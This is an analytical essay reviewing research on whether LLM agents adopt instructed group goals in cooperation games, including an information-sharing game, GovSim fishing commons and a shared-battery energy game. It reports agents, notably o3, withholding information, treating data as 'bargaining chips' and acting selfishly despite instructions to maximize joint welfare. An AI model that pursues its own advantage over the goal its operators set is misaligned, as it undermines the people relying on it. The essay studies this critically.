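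An instruction can also conflict with other parts of the prompt. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four agents play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in 53 environmental scenarios. They varied whether the agents got a persona (a description of their character's motives) and whether they saw a payoff table. All four models they tested are small by current standards.

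In 12 of the scenarios, the payoffs made the polluting outcome a Nash equilibrium. With personas, the agents almost never reached this outcome, even when they could see the payoffs. Without personas and with the payoffs visible, Qwen-7B reached it in 65% of runs and the larger Qwen-32B in 90%. The other two models, from the Llama and Mistral families, never did.

Results from the other 41 scenarios cast doubt on the idea that the Qwen models pursue payoffs when they have no persona. The payoffs in those scenarios favored clean production, so agents that followed them should have done well. But without personas, Qwen-32B reached a Nash equilibrium in 96% of runs when the payoffs were hidden and 17% when they were visible. Perhaps seeing the payoff table made these agents lean toward selfish-looking choices whatever the numbers were. The researchers also told agents without personas to act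 strategically, so the payoffs were not the only remaining influence on their choices.

The wording of the persona mattered too. Manoranjan and Gaikwad tried seven versions for each scenario and found more than two different outcomes on average, and as many as five. The test therefore needs more than one wording of the group goal, and that goal should replace any conflicting goals in the prompt. If a prompt contains both "you are a ruthless trader" and "maximize joint welfare," the agent's score will partly depend on which one it follows.

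### Checking whether the goal took hold

The simplest check is to ask each agent what its goal is. Andreoni did something similar when he asked his students, after the last round, which choices would have earned them the most in two hypothetical situations. Two students in each group of 40 got it wrong. This kind of check is easier with language models because a researcher can copy an agent mid-run and question the copy without disturbing the game. A wrong answer suggests that the agent misread the instruction or lost track of it, but a right answer is weak evidence that the agent adopted the goal, since it can repeat a sentence from its prompt and then do something else.

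Choices are better evidence, provided they are simple enough that only the motive matters. For example, an agent might have to pick option A or B, where each gives one amount to the agent and another to somebody else. The first choice in this table comes from an experiment that Phelps and Russell describe, and the other three are made up for illustration.

| Option A (agent, other) | Option B (agent, other) | Highest total | Highest own payoff | Highest payoff for the other | Most equal | Furthest ahead |
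|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600, 300 | 500, 700 | B | A | B | B | A |
| 500, 500 | 450, 750 | B | A | B | A | A |
| 600, 200 | 300, 400 | A | A | B | B | A |
| 500, 500 | 400, 100 | A | A | A | A | B |

Of these five goals, only maximizing the total produces the answers B, B, A, A. An agent that answers A, A, A, A after being told to maximize joint welfare is probably still pursuing its own payoff. The researcher can rule out arithmetic errors by printing the totals next to the options. Shuffling the options and rewording the question, as Phelps and Russell did, also helps in case the agent favors the letter A.

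These choices are a fairly easy test. In the first, the agent gives up 100 to raise the total by 300, so a λ just over a third is enough. An agent could pass and still take the eleventh fish, because leaving it requires a λ above 0.6. A harder question would offer 500 each, or 400 for the agent and 610 for the other. Agents would need a λ above 10 to prefer the second option, since they would give up 100 to raise the total by only 10.

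A researcher can also take the question from the game. In the fish pool, the researcher could ask whether the agent would rather end the year with 120 fish and a group total of 600, or with 120.6 fish and a group total of 599. Asking whether it would rather take 10 fish or 60 in the first month would be a poor check, because a selfish agent that expects the others to show restraint should also say 10. Some games already contain a suitable choice, such as whether to pass on free information, which o3 often declined to do until Yadav and colleagues added a small bonus.

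An agent that fails these checks has not fully adopted the goal, so its low score in the game is poor evidence of incompetence. Passing is less conclusive, because the full game may last much longer and involve rivals. An agent that answers a two-line question generously may start competing once it sees others getting ahead.

Many agents also write out their reasoning, but the text may not show their motives, because the prompt often supplies the words. In one of Phelps and Russell's transcripts, the prompt describes an agent who values teamwork, and the agent explains its first choice by writing that "cooperation and teamwork are important." The agent did cooperate, but it might have written the same sentence for any choice it could present as good for the team. Asking for an explanation can also change what an agent does, which is one reason the researchers asked only some of their agents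 for one.

Reading thousands of explanations usually requires another model, which introduces its own errors. Li and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-pro, one of the models under study, to sort the agents' reasoning into themes. It classified its own reasoning as centered on the collective and o3-mini's as centered on personal gain. The agents' actions show the same difference, but the explanations don't independently confirm it, because one of the models being compared classified them.

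An agent's written reasoning is most useful when it goes against the instruction. An agent told to maximize the group's catch has little reason to write that it wants more fish than its neighbors unless that is affecting its choice. Explanations can also reveal possibilities that the researcher hadn't considered. Andreoni would not have learned about the student who wanted to give others a chance if he hadn't asked the students to describe their strategies.

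## A full trial: sharing information that costs nothing to give

Yadav and colleagues built their game around one choice, whether to send another agent a piece of information it needs. The sender keeps its own copy. In the formula V = u + λW, sending leaves the agent's own payoff u unchanged and helps raise joint welfare W, so an agent that gives the group any weight (λ > 0) should send.

### The rules

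Ten agents, all copies of the same model, work for a made-up company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales figures, and each agent starts with a different set of them. Each agent always has two open tasks, and each task requires four pieces that the game picks at random from the 100. An agent that holds all four can submit the task, which earns it $10,000 and a new task.

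In each round, the agents take turns in a random order. On its turn, an agent can ask for pieces, send pieces and submit tasks, with no limit and at no charge. A public directory lists who holds which pieces. An agent can also send a false value. This halves what the submitting agent earns from the task, but the sender loses nothing.

Suppose agent 4 needs the second-quarter sales figures, and the directory shows that agent 1 has them, so agent 4 asks for them. On its next turn, agent 1 sees the request and either sends the figures or doesn't. If it sends them, both agents have the figures, agent 4 is one step closer to $10,000, and agent 1 is as well off as before.

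The prompt tells every agent that "your goal is maximizing the system's overall revenue" and asks it to cooperate with the others. The agents' own payoffs give them no reason to share and no reason to refuse. Yadav and colleagues call this mismatch the instruction-utility gap. Here, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player should be indifferent. (It might still hold a piece back in the hope of trading it, since the agents meet again every round.)

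The study had no ordinary condition, so the scores give us C, the joint welfare of instructed agents, but not S. We therefore can't tell how much the instruction helped.

As a reference, the researchers used scripted agents that follow the ask, send and submit protocol and request each missing piece from every listed holder. An exchange takes two rounds, one for asking and one for submitting, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in ten exchanges. The script averaged 204, slightly more than expected, because agents collect pieces along the way and sometimes get a new task they can finish at once.

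### Scores, and two ways of automating half the exchange

Yadav and colleagues ran each of eight models five times. They also ran two variants of the game to find out whether the agents were failing to help or failing to use help. In the first, which they treat as a measure of cooperation, the system asked for every missing piece on the agents' behalf in every round, so no agent had to remember to ask. In the second, which they treat as a measure of competence, the system truthfully answered every request, so no agent depended on another's willingness to share.

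| Model | Tasks completed | Share of the script's 204 | Share with requests automated | Share with replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161.0 | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62.2 | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
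| o3 | 34.4 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

When the system did the sharing, o3 reached 94.9% of the script's output, so it clearly knew how to ask for pieces and submit tasks. When the system did the asking and o3 had to do the sharing, it reached only 15.2%. These results make it hard to believe the usual reading of the test, which attributes all the shortfalls in the third column to a lack of competence. That reading would also make o3 about a third as competent as o3-mini, though o3 is generally the stronger model. Gemini-2.5-Flash had the opposite problem, doing well when the system asked for it and badly when it had to ask for itself.

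Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini fail mainly because they don't cooperate, even though the prompt tells them to. In a summary for general readers, Yadav and colleagues write that many models "refused." If their conclusion is right, the usual reading is wrong for these models.

They also conclude that capability does not predict cooperation. The scores correlated at only 0.16 with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. But eight models are too few to show much. By a standard calculation, which the paper does not include, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the true relationship could be strongly negative or strongly positive.

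### What the agents wrote

Each round, every agent had to write a short note of "private thoughts" along with its actions. The researchers searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding information, leverage, bargaining, or putting the agent's own tasks first, and counted any note with such a phrase as "hard defection." They left out phrases like "wait for a response," which can be innocent.

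By this count, 39.3% of o3's notes contained hard defection, compared with 8.1% for GPT-5-mini and none for Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip." Market terms such as "trade" and "leverage" appeared 27 times per thousand words in o3's notes and about once per thousand in Gemini-2.5-Pro's. Nothing in the rules calls for trading, so the idea seems to have come from o3.

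These notes are decent evidence about o3, because they go against the instruction. But the required format puts the actions before the thoughts, and a language model writes its answer in order, so a note can't have caused the actions above it and may just be a justification. o3 also reasons before it answers, but the researchers analyzed only the notes. Each agent also sees its earlier notes in later rounds, so one early remark about bargaining could have led to many more.

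Another problem is that several models' notes don't seem to come from the runs in the table above. The researchers list the average number of completed tasks next to each model's defection rate, and for o3 it matches the main result. For o3-mini, it is 27.2 tasks instead of 102.8, and for DeepSeek-R1, it is 156.4 instead of 93.5. The o3-mini figure fits poorly with the researchers' conclusion, because only 0.1% of the model's notes contained hard defection. It apparently did very badly in these runs while almost never writing about withholding anything.

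### Did the agents know that they would keep a copy?

Yadav and colleagues quote this o3 note as a sign of defection: "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." In the game as they describe it, a sender always keeps what it sends, so the note makes little sense, though it would if o3 thought that sending a piece meant losing it.

The prompt may have given it that idea. The paper includes the agents' full instructions, which don't specify that a sender keeps its copy but do tell agents to use the sending action to "transfer" information. An agent that takes "transfer" literally will see the pieces as scarce goods. Even if it cares only about the group, it has a reason to keep the pieces its own tasks require, and swapping pieces looks like a sensible way to get each one where it is most useful.

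This can't be the whole explanation. Each agent sees a list of its holdings every round, so after its first send it could notice that it still had the piece. Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had the same instructions and shared freely. Still, the case for a failure of motive depends on the agents knowing that they keep what they send, and one sentence in the instructions would have made that clear. Without it, some of what looks like unwillingness could be a misunderstanding of the rules, which is a failure of information or competence.

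### Automated requests don't isolate willingness

Unwillingness to share does not easily explain o3-mini's low score in this variant. Its score fell from 50.4% to 17.2% when requests were automated, even though automation left the agents with less to do. In the original game, where o3-mini also had to ask for information itself, it answered 94.6% of requests and finished about three times as many tasks.

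GPT-5-mini's result is even harder to explain. When requests were automated, it answered 65% of them, up from 45%, but completed half as many tasks. Withholding alone can't account for that drop.

Part of the answer is that agents in this variant still had to submit their own tasks, and they often didn't. With requests automated, "pipeline efficiency," the share of completable tasks that agents submitted, was 43% for o3, 61% for o3-mini and 71% for GPT-5-mini, compared with 96% for Gemini-2.5-Pro. An agent that fails to submit a completable task gives up $10,000 of its own, which neither selfishness nor loyalty to the group explains. The unsubmitted task also takes up one of the agent's two places, so a new task can't arrive there.

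It is unclear why they failed to submit. The system sent requests every round to every listed holder of every missing piece, and some models may have lost track of their own work among the messages. Or they may have distrusted the values other agents sent, since the prompt warns that agents can falsify information. Distrust could also explain why o3 submitted everything it could when the system answered its requests, always with true values. But even a task with a false value earns half the usual amount, so never submitting it is still a mistake.

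The efficiency figures also can't simply be the share of completable tasks that agents submitted. An agent keeps a task until it submits it and never has more than two, so ten agents can have at most 20 completable tasks left at the end of the game. In the original game, o3 submitted 34 tasks, so its efficiency would be at least 34 out of 54, or 63%, but the paper reports 45%. Perhaps the measure counts a waiting task again in every round. If so, the figures would still show that agents held tasks they could have submitted, but not how many.

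*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) divides failures like these more carefully, by whether messages can carry the necessary information, whether agents identify and send the relevant evidence, and whether recipients use it correctly. In the game by Yadav and colleagues, messages can carry all of that information, because a piece is just a name and a number. The variant with automated requests was supposed to measure sending, but its score also depends on whether recipients use what they get. A better variant would automate submissions too, so that agents only had to send. The researchers could then log each attempt to send, to distinguish agents that never tried from agents that got the format wrong.

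The paper gives two different sets of figures for the share of requests each model answered, which makes this more direct measure hard to use. In the main results, o3-mini answered 94.6% of requests and GPT-4.1-mini answered 77.0%. In a later comparison of games of different lengths, the figures for 20-round games are 70.5% and 15.8%. The task counts are identical in both places, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers counted replies.

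A low response rate may also do little harm. When the researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 an explicit protocol, it answered only 57% of requests but completed 166 tasks, more than any model in the original game. Agents can ask several holders for the same piece and need only one of them to reply. So o3's response rate of 60% isn't enough to show that it was holding the group back.

### What the interventions add

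The three changes to the game (the protocol, the sharing bonus and the hidden revenues) also test the diagnosis. The researchers expected the protocol to help models that lacked competence, and they expected the bonus of $1,000 for each piece of information shared to help models that lacked the will to cooperate.

o3 fits this story fairly well. The protocol raised its output by 83%, to 63 tasks, and the bonus raised it by 191%, to 100. The protocol told o3 in so many words to send information to agents that asked for it, and o3's response rate did not go up. With the bonus, it rose from 60% to 69%. Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which already shared freely, barely responded to either change.

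GPT-5-mini doesn't fit, because it gained more from the protocol (99%) than from the bonus (75%), even though in the variants with automation it looks like a model that can do the work but doesn't share. In discussing the interventions, Yadav and colleagues list it among the models limited by competence. o3-mini, their other example of an uncooperative model, also gained slightly more from the protocol.

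Even in o3's case, the bonus could have worked in more than one way. It gives a selfish agent a reason to share, but it could also show a group-minded agent that sharing matters, if the agent hadn't already realized this. If the agents counted bonuses as part of the system's revenue, sharing served the group goal more directly than before. And if o3 believed it lost the pieces it sent, the bonus compensated it for the imagined loss.

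The researchers hid the other agents' revenues to test for rivalry. In the original game, every agent saw a board with everyone's earnings, which might encourage a model to treat the game as a contest. With the earnings hidden, o3-mini's output rose by 29% and GPT-5-mini's by 49%. But the researchers removed other text at the same time, so the gains could come from less rivalry or from a shorter prompt. o3 seemed the model most likely to be competing, and its output rose by 22%, from 34 tasks to 42. The margin of error was about 13, so there may have been no effect.

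The evidence suggests that o3 did not fully adopt the group's goal. It wrote about bargaining in over a third of its notes, and it responded more to money than to an explicit instruction. I put much less weight on the verdict for GPT-5-mini, and I think the verdict for o3-mini is probably wrong. o3-mini answered most requests, almost never wrote about withholding, and did worse when the researchers took over some of its work. Its failure in the automated variant looks more like confusion.

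### The script is not a ceiling

Yadav and colleagues call the script's 204 tasks the "perfect-play ceiling," but agents could do much better with a different plan. If every agent sent everything it had to all the others in the first round, all ten agents would hold all 100 pieces from the second round on, and each could submit two tasks per round. The group would complete at least 10 × 2 × 19 = 380 tasks in the remaining 19 rounds. The paper doesn't consider this plan, but the figure follows from its rules.

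The environment seems to allow agents to send pieces that nobody has requested. According to the researchers, a response rate above 100% indicates such sends, and Gemini-2.5-Pro's was 108%. But the prompt discourages them: it describes the sending action as a way to send information "to an agent who requested it" and requires agents to request whatever they want from others.

A similar plan works even if agents may only answer requests. In the first round, each agent could ask for every piece it lacks, including those it doesn't need yet. All the replies would arrive by the end of the second round, and the group could complete at least 10 × 2 × 18 = 360 tasks in the remaining 18 rounds. Neither plan requires a central planner or information the agents don't have.

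The script's score is therefore only a reference point, far below the computed optimum. Against 380 tasks, Gemini-2.5-Pro's 161 is 42% and o3's 34 is 9%. No model found the better plan, including those the researchers describe as near-perfect cooperators. Some of the shortfall that all eight models share may therefore come from poor planning, and some from a prompt that points agents toward asking and answering.

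The script may also have had an advantage in timing. Under the stated rules, when only one agent holds a piece, a request for it can arrive after that agent has already moved. If the holder then moves after the asker in the next round, the piece arrives too late for the asker to submit on time. With random turn orders, this should happen to one in four requests for such pieces. Yet in a ten-round game, the scripted agents completed exactly 100 tasks, ten each, which would be very unlikely if a quarter of the replies were late. The system probably delivered the script's messages without making them wait for a turn. If so, agents that followed the same policy perfectly in the real game would score below 204, and 79% may understate how well Gemini-2.5-Pro played the asking-and-answering plan.

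### Longer games and larger groups

The researchers varied the length of the game to check that their results weren't specific to 20 rounds. Gemini-2.5-Pro's output grew steadily, from 77 tasks in ten rounds to 161 in 20 and 262 in 30. DeepSeek-R1 completed 76 tasks in ten rounds, only 84 in 20, and then 215 in 30. A stable tendency to withhold information wouldn't produce that pattern. The margin of error for the 20-round games is 31 tasks, so a few of them probably went badly wrong. GPT-5-mini's output was also uneven, though less so, at 66, 75 and 123 tasks. Because the main results come from 20-round games, they may understate how well DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-mini can do this task and overstate how much the protocol helped them.

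They also doubled the number of agents to 20. They report that pipeline efficiency dropped sharply for nearly every model, from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini. They take this as evidence that larger groups create coordination problems.

Most of the collapse comes from comparing two different measures. For all eight models, the efficiency figure for 20 agents equals the number of completed tasks divided by 400, apart from rounding. For example, o3-mini completed 187 tasks, and 187 / 400 is 46.8%. The figures for ten agents are instead the share of completable tasks that agents submitted. A fair comparison would use the number of tasks that ten agents completed, divided by 200. The paper gives those figures in its comparison of games of different lengths.

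| Model | 10 agents, as reported | 10 agents, tasks divided by 200 | 20 agents, tasks divided by 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 99.8% | 80.5% | 73.2% |
| o3-mini | 95.4% | 51.4% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 95.1% | 37.6% | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.7% | 66.0% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 42.2% | 20.4% |
| o3 | 44.6% | 17.2% | 18.4% |

On the same measure, larger groups still generally do worse, but most of the declines are modest. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 do much worse, while o3, whose efficiency had supposedly more than halved, does about as well as before.

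### Other games and newer models

There seems to be no published replication of this game yet, and all eight models date from 2025. Results from other settings give some idea of what might hold up, though none tests quite the same thing.

In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models puzzles that a single model can usually solve when it has all the information. They then split the information between two copies of the model and let them talk. The collaboration tax is the single model's score minus the pair's score. This is a clever baseline because it compares the pair with the same model working alone rather than with a script. But it doesn't isolate motive, because a pair could lose points by withholding information or by communicating badly.

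In the puzzles, the weakest models lost about half their success when they had to work in pairs, and the loss shrank steadily as models became more capable. Yadav and colleagues found no such trend in the information-sharing game, possibly because every agent had its own revenue and could see everyone else's. Each pair in the puzzles produced a single joint answer, so the agents had no separate earnings to compete over. If that explains the difference, capable models collaborate well, but less reliably when something suggests a contest.

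Sun and colleagues trace the failures to how the agents talked. In failed runs, agents more often stated things neither had been told, failed to ask their partner for missing facts, failed to combine the two halves before answering, and accepted an answer without checking it. A prompt that addressed all four habits recovered a substantial part of the loss. It is hard to tell from the score alone whether an agent deliberately withheld a fact or didn't share it because nobody asked.

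Withholding is also hard to measure after training. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes a method that rewards agents for sharing useful information. After training, the agents shared more of their private information on the HiddenBench test and ignored their teammates' input less often across three tests. But the rate of "information withholding," as defined by a standard list of failures in multi-agent systems, stayed almost the same (18.5% compared with 18.7%). Either the training missed some kind of withholding, or the two ways of measuring it measure different things.

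More recent models still differ widely in whether they leave information where others can use it. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents worked on tasks where one agent's intermediate result was useful to another. Nobody told them that other agents existed, and the prompt described the shared store as a convenience for their own use. GPT-5.4 saved its result in 48 of 50 runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 9 of 50, and Gemini 3.7 Flash in none of 100. Because the agents didn't know they had partners, these differences reflect working habits rather than motives. In an instructed run, a habit of not saving results could lower the group's score even if every agent had adopted the group's goal.

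## Shared resources and public goods

In the information-sharing game, an agent could help by sending a single message and lost nothing by doing so. Protecting a shared resource is harder because an agent has to give something up and work out how much. Greed and miscalculation can both deplete the resource, and researchers have often blamed one without ruling out the other.

### GovSim

Most commons experiments with language models are based on GovSim, whose rules are close to those of the fish pool. Piatti and colleagues had five copies of one model share a lake with 100 tons of fish. After each monthly catch, the agents learn what everyone took and can talk. If the stock falls below 5 tons, nobody can fish again. The game lasts 12 months, but the instructions don't include an end date. Two other versions use the same numbers with different stories, one about shepherds on a shared pasture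 and the other about factory owners on a river.

The prompt gives each agent its own goal of earning as much as it can over many months. It doesn't mention the group's total, and the researchers tried not to nudge agents toward cooperation or greed. The original GovSim runs are therefore an ordinary condition, and they give us S but not C.

GovSim's two main measures are survival, meaning how long the stock lasts, and efficiency:

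efficiency = total catch / 600, capped at 100%

The 600 tons is the optimum from the fish pool. GovSim's own optimum is slightly higher, because the lake doesn't have to be full at the end. Agents that knew the last month was coming could empty the lake then and finish with 650 tons, which the formula would also score as 100%. A group that empties the lake in the first month still gets 100 tons, so it scores 16.7%.

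In the 2024 results, which are now dated, GPT-4o did best, lasting the full year in 8 of its 15 runs with an average efficiency of 55%. Many smaller models usually emptied the lake in the first month. Piatti and colleagues concluded that most models failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of their actions on the group.

The best evidence comes from separate quizzes of 150 problems each. In two of them, models had to give the largest sustainable catch, and their scores accounted for 76% and 82% of the differences in survival time between models. In a third, each model chose a catch on its own, and scores accounted for 92%. No model chose a sustainable catch more than 30% of the time on that quiz, so talking to the others evidently helped the better models a good deal.

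These are strong correlations, but models that are better at arithmetic also tend to differ in size and training, which could affect their goals too. The third quiz also tests what the model would take from the lake rather than how much can be taken sustainably, so a greedy model would fail it even if its reasoning were correct. The calculation quizzes are better evidence of inability. Even so, later papers tend to repeat the conclusion as settled. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, a 2026 study in which one agent may seize whatever is left in the pool, attributes most GovSim failures to an inability to reason about the future. That may well be right, but the original runs alone are not enough to establish it.

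### A hint with the answer in it

Piatti and colleagues also tried to improve the agents' behavior with universalization, the moral habit of asking "what if everybody did that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone takes more than a certain number of tons, the stock will shrink next month. The researchers supplied the number, which is the sustainable share: 10 tons each when five agents fish a full lake.

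The sentence worked well. Average survival rose by four months and efficiency by 24 percentage points. But it combines a moral cue with the solution to the hardest calculation in the game. It may also help agents coordinate, because an agent that expects the others to have read the same number has less reason to fear that they will empty the lake. The gain could come from any of these, so it can't separate competence from motive. (When Yuan and colleagues ran GovSim without conversation, they took this sentence out as well.)

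A reproduction gives a better idea of the sentence's effect. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, reran the lake version three times per model, using several of the original models and some new ones. The table shows some of their results. The highest sustainable catch is 120 tons per agent.

| Model | Months survived | Catch per agent | Months with the added sentence | Catch with the added sentence |
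|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 120.0 | 12 | 120.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 119.4 | 12 | 120.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 71.3 | 12 | 115.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 | 23.3 | 12 | 74.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 23.0 | 12 | 66.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 20.0 | 12 | 120.0 |

GPT-4-turbo got a perfect score without a hint, although each agent was told to look after its own income. Agents with individual goals can therefore reach the best outcome in this game, at least when they can talk to each other.

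GPT-4o is the most informative case. Its agents kept the lake's fish from dying out all year but caught only about 60% of what they could have. Greed can't explain this shortfall, since greedy agents would have caught more. The added sentence warns against taking too much, so if it worked as a moral appeal for restraint, it should have made such cautious agents catch less, if anything. Instead, their catch rose by more than half, probably because they had been unsure how much was safe to take and the sentence gave them the number.

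It is much harder to say why the sentence helped GPT-4o-mini, which went from the worst possible result to the best. Curvo and colleagues printed a conversation from a mixed group in which a GPT-4o-mini agent took 20 tons and then said, "I thought it might help me get ahead." The remark may reflect greed or rivalry, or the agent may only have been agreeing with another agent, which had just suggested that the GPT-4o-mini agent wanted to maximize its income.

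Splitting the sentence in two would help test whether competence explains its effect. One group of agents could be told that the lake can lose 50 tons this month and still recover, with no mention of what everyone does. Another group could be asked to imagine everyone acting as they do, without being given a number. If the number alone produced the full effect, competence would be the better explanation.

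### When good intentions aren't enough

Curvo and colleagues also put different models in the same group to see whether capable agents could rescue less capable ones. One GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents took too much from the lake at first, then cut back after talking to the others, and the lake lasted all year. When the other four were GPT-4-turbo agents, the GPT-4o-mini agent also cut back, but the lake lasted only 3.7 months on average.

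Keeping to a catch limit that is safe only for a full lake would produce almost exactly that result, though the paper doesn't discuss this mistake. Suppose the weaker agent takes 20 tons in the first month and the others take 10 each. The lake recovers to 80 tons, not 100. If every agent then takes 10 tons a month, the stock falls to 60, then 20, and runs out in the fourth month. The agents end up with an average of 36 tons each, close to the mixed groups' average of 32. A group could collapse this way while every agent was honoring its agreement. The DeepSeek-V3 agents avoided it by taking less than usual when the stock was low.

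The results of another variation are harder to explain by a simple lack of skill. The researchers replaced the lake with a shared house where trash piles up and agents have to spend time removing it. They describe the two games as mathematically equivalent, yet most models that had depleted the lake kept the house livable for the full year. The agents sometimes discussed taking turns, which they never did when fishing.

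The difference may reflect greater knowledge of chores than of fisheries, or a stronger tendency to avoid losses. It may also come from a tendency to choose large numbers, which would lead an agent to take too many fish from a lake but do plenty of cleaning in a house. Whichever explanation is right, a low score in one version of a game is weak evidence that a model can't handle the underlying problem.

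### Changing how agents regard one another

Several studies have changed GovSim agents' motives more loosely, by altering their attitudes or values instead of telling them to maximize the group's total catch. Huang and colleagues, for example, compared selfish and prosocial agents.

In an early attempt of this kind, Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents that had been fishing together for three months. They told the newcomer to maximize its own profit and be indifferent to everyone else's welfare. Efficiency fell from 55% to 31%. The newcomer also hadn't seen the group's earlier agreements, so its goal may not fully explain the fall.

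Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, varied attitudes more systematically. They told agents how they regarded one another, on a scale from −1 (hostility and resentment) to 1 (kindness and affection), and asked them to consider this in every decision. In other runs, the numbers stood for trust or for how readily agents followed one another's suggestions. The researchers combined survival, overuse, catch and equality into one score out of 100.

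In groups of three, friendly agents usually did better than hostile ones. The difference was clear in 10 of 12 comparisons, and for GPT-4.1 it exceeded 80 points every time. GPT-4.1 agents had the skill to manage the lake, but hostility stopped them from using it.

In groups of five, GPT-4.1 scored about the same when told that relations were friendly as it did with the ordinary prompt, which mentioned no relations. A researcher who compared only friendly and hostile agents would correctly conclude that motive matters a great deal, but would also have to test the ordinary prompt to learn whether unfriendliness explained the ordinary agents' failures.

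Shen and colleagues also told agents that all their relations were neutral. This should have changed nothing, but in groups of three it lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons. The extra text may have distracted the agents, or calling a relation neutral may have made it seem cold. Either way, an added instruction can hurt performance without giving agents a worse goal. Researchers could check for this in an instructed run by giving the ordinary agents an equally long passage about their individual goals.

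Altruistic values don't reliably help either. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) started some groups with beliefs such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" and others with beliefs such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant." Smaller models often survived longer when they started out selfish, and altruistic groups sometimes caught so little that they starved. In the study's tests with scripted agents, altruistic groups did better in harsh environments and selfish groups did better in rich ones.

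This comes close to directly comparing selfish and group goals, but preserving a lake isn't the same as maximizing what a group gets from it. A group of altruists could have followed its instructions perfectly and still starved. Each belief also recommends a way of fishing.

Sometimes the best total requires something that agents find objectionable. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets GovSim agents write rules as short programs and vote on them. In its harshest version, fishing alone can't support all five agents. Agents drafted laws that would have saved the group, including laws that removed members, and then voted them down. Since they had found a solution, lack of skill doesn't explain the vote, and neither does ordinary selfishness. An agent told to maximize joint welfare might also reject a solution it finds objectionable, and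 a researcher who looked only at the score would mistake that refusal for incompetence.

### Draining a shared battery

The energy experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues has the clearest calculation of what agents could have achieved. Four copies of one model each run a household with solar power for 24 rounds. By day, a household has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of spare electricity, which it can store in its own battery or contribute to a shared reserve. At night it needs 10 kWh, but it can reduce this by up to 3 kWh by switching things off. It covers what it can from its battery and requests the rest from the reserve. If the reserve runs short, every household gets the same fraction of its request and buys the remainder from the grid.

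The reserve also refills itself, fastest when it is half full. It can hold 60 kWh and starts at 30. Heavy use and deep discharge gradually reduce its capacity.

The prompt instructs each agent to maintain its own electricity supply throughout the run while limiting both grid purchases and the demand it switches off. It includes a warning that heavy use will hurt everyone, "including you," but no instruction to cooperate or preserve the reserve. The agents can't talk to each other and see only the current state, so an agent might learn that the reserve holds 20 kWh without knowing that it held 22 the night before.

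Once the households' batteries have used up their initial charge, the four together need 11 kWh a night from the reserve. The researchers kept this fixed and changed how fast the reserve refills. They scored each run by its reserve gap:

reserve gap = (1/T) × Σ max(0, M − R) / M

T is the number of rounds, R is the level of the reserve at the end of a round, and M is the level at which the reserve refills fastest, which is half its current capacity. The formula averages the proportional shortfall below M over all rounds. A reserve that always stood at half of M would have a gap of 0.5, and one that never fell below M would have a gap of 0.

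Each language model figure in the table is an average over ten runs at low reasoning effort. The columns compare the 11 kWh of demand with the most the reserve can regain in a round.

| | Demand 20% below peak renewal | Demand equal to peak renewal | Demand 10% above | Demand 20% above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
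| Grok-4.3 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Computed selfish users, discount factor 0.90 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.356 | 0.582 |
| Computed selfish users, discount factor 0.95 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Computed planner, discount factor 0.95 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The discount factor sets how much later rounds count. At 0.95, each round counts 5% less than the one before, so a loss about 14 rounds away matters half as much as a loss now. At 0.90, the same is true of a loss about seven rounds away.

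With a discount factor of 0.95, both the planner and the selfish users keep the reserve healthy at every level of scarcity. At 0.90, the planner still does, but the selfish users drain it. The models' gaps resemble those of selfish users with a discount factor between 0.90 and 0.92. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe the models as behaving like "impatient optimisers," but add that this describes the path of the reserve, not what happens inside a model.

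### The rule that Grok seems to have followed

An even simpler rule fits Grok-4.3's results. Each agent stores all its spare electricity, switches nothing off, and asks the reserve for everything it still needs. Under the published equations, this rule gives a reserve gap of 0.355 when demand is 10% above peak renewal and about 0.58 when it is 20% above. Grok's averages were 0.355 and 0.576. In the 20% condition, the rule empties the reserve in round 14, and Grok's runs emptied it in round 14.3 on average.

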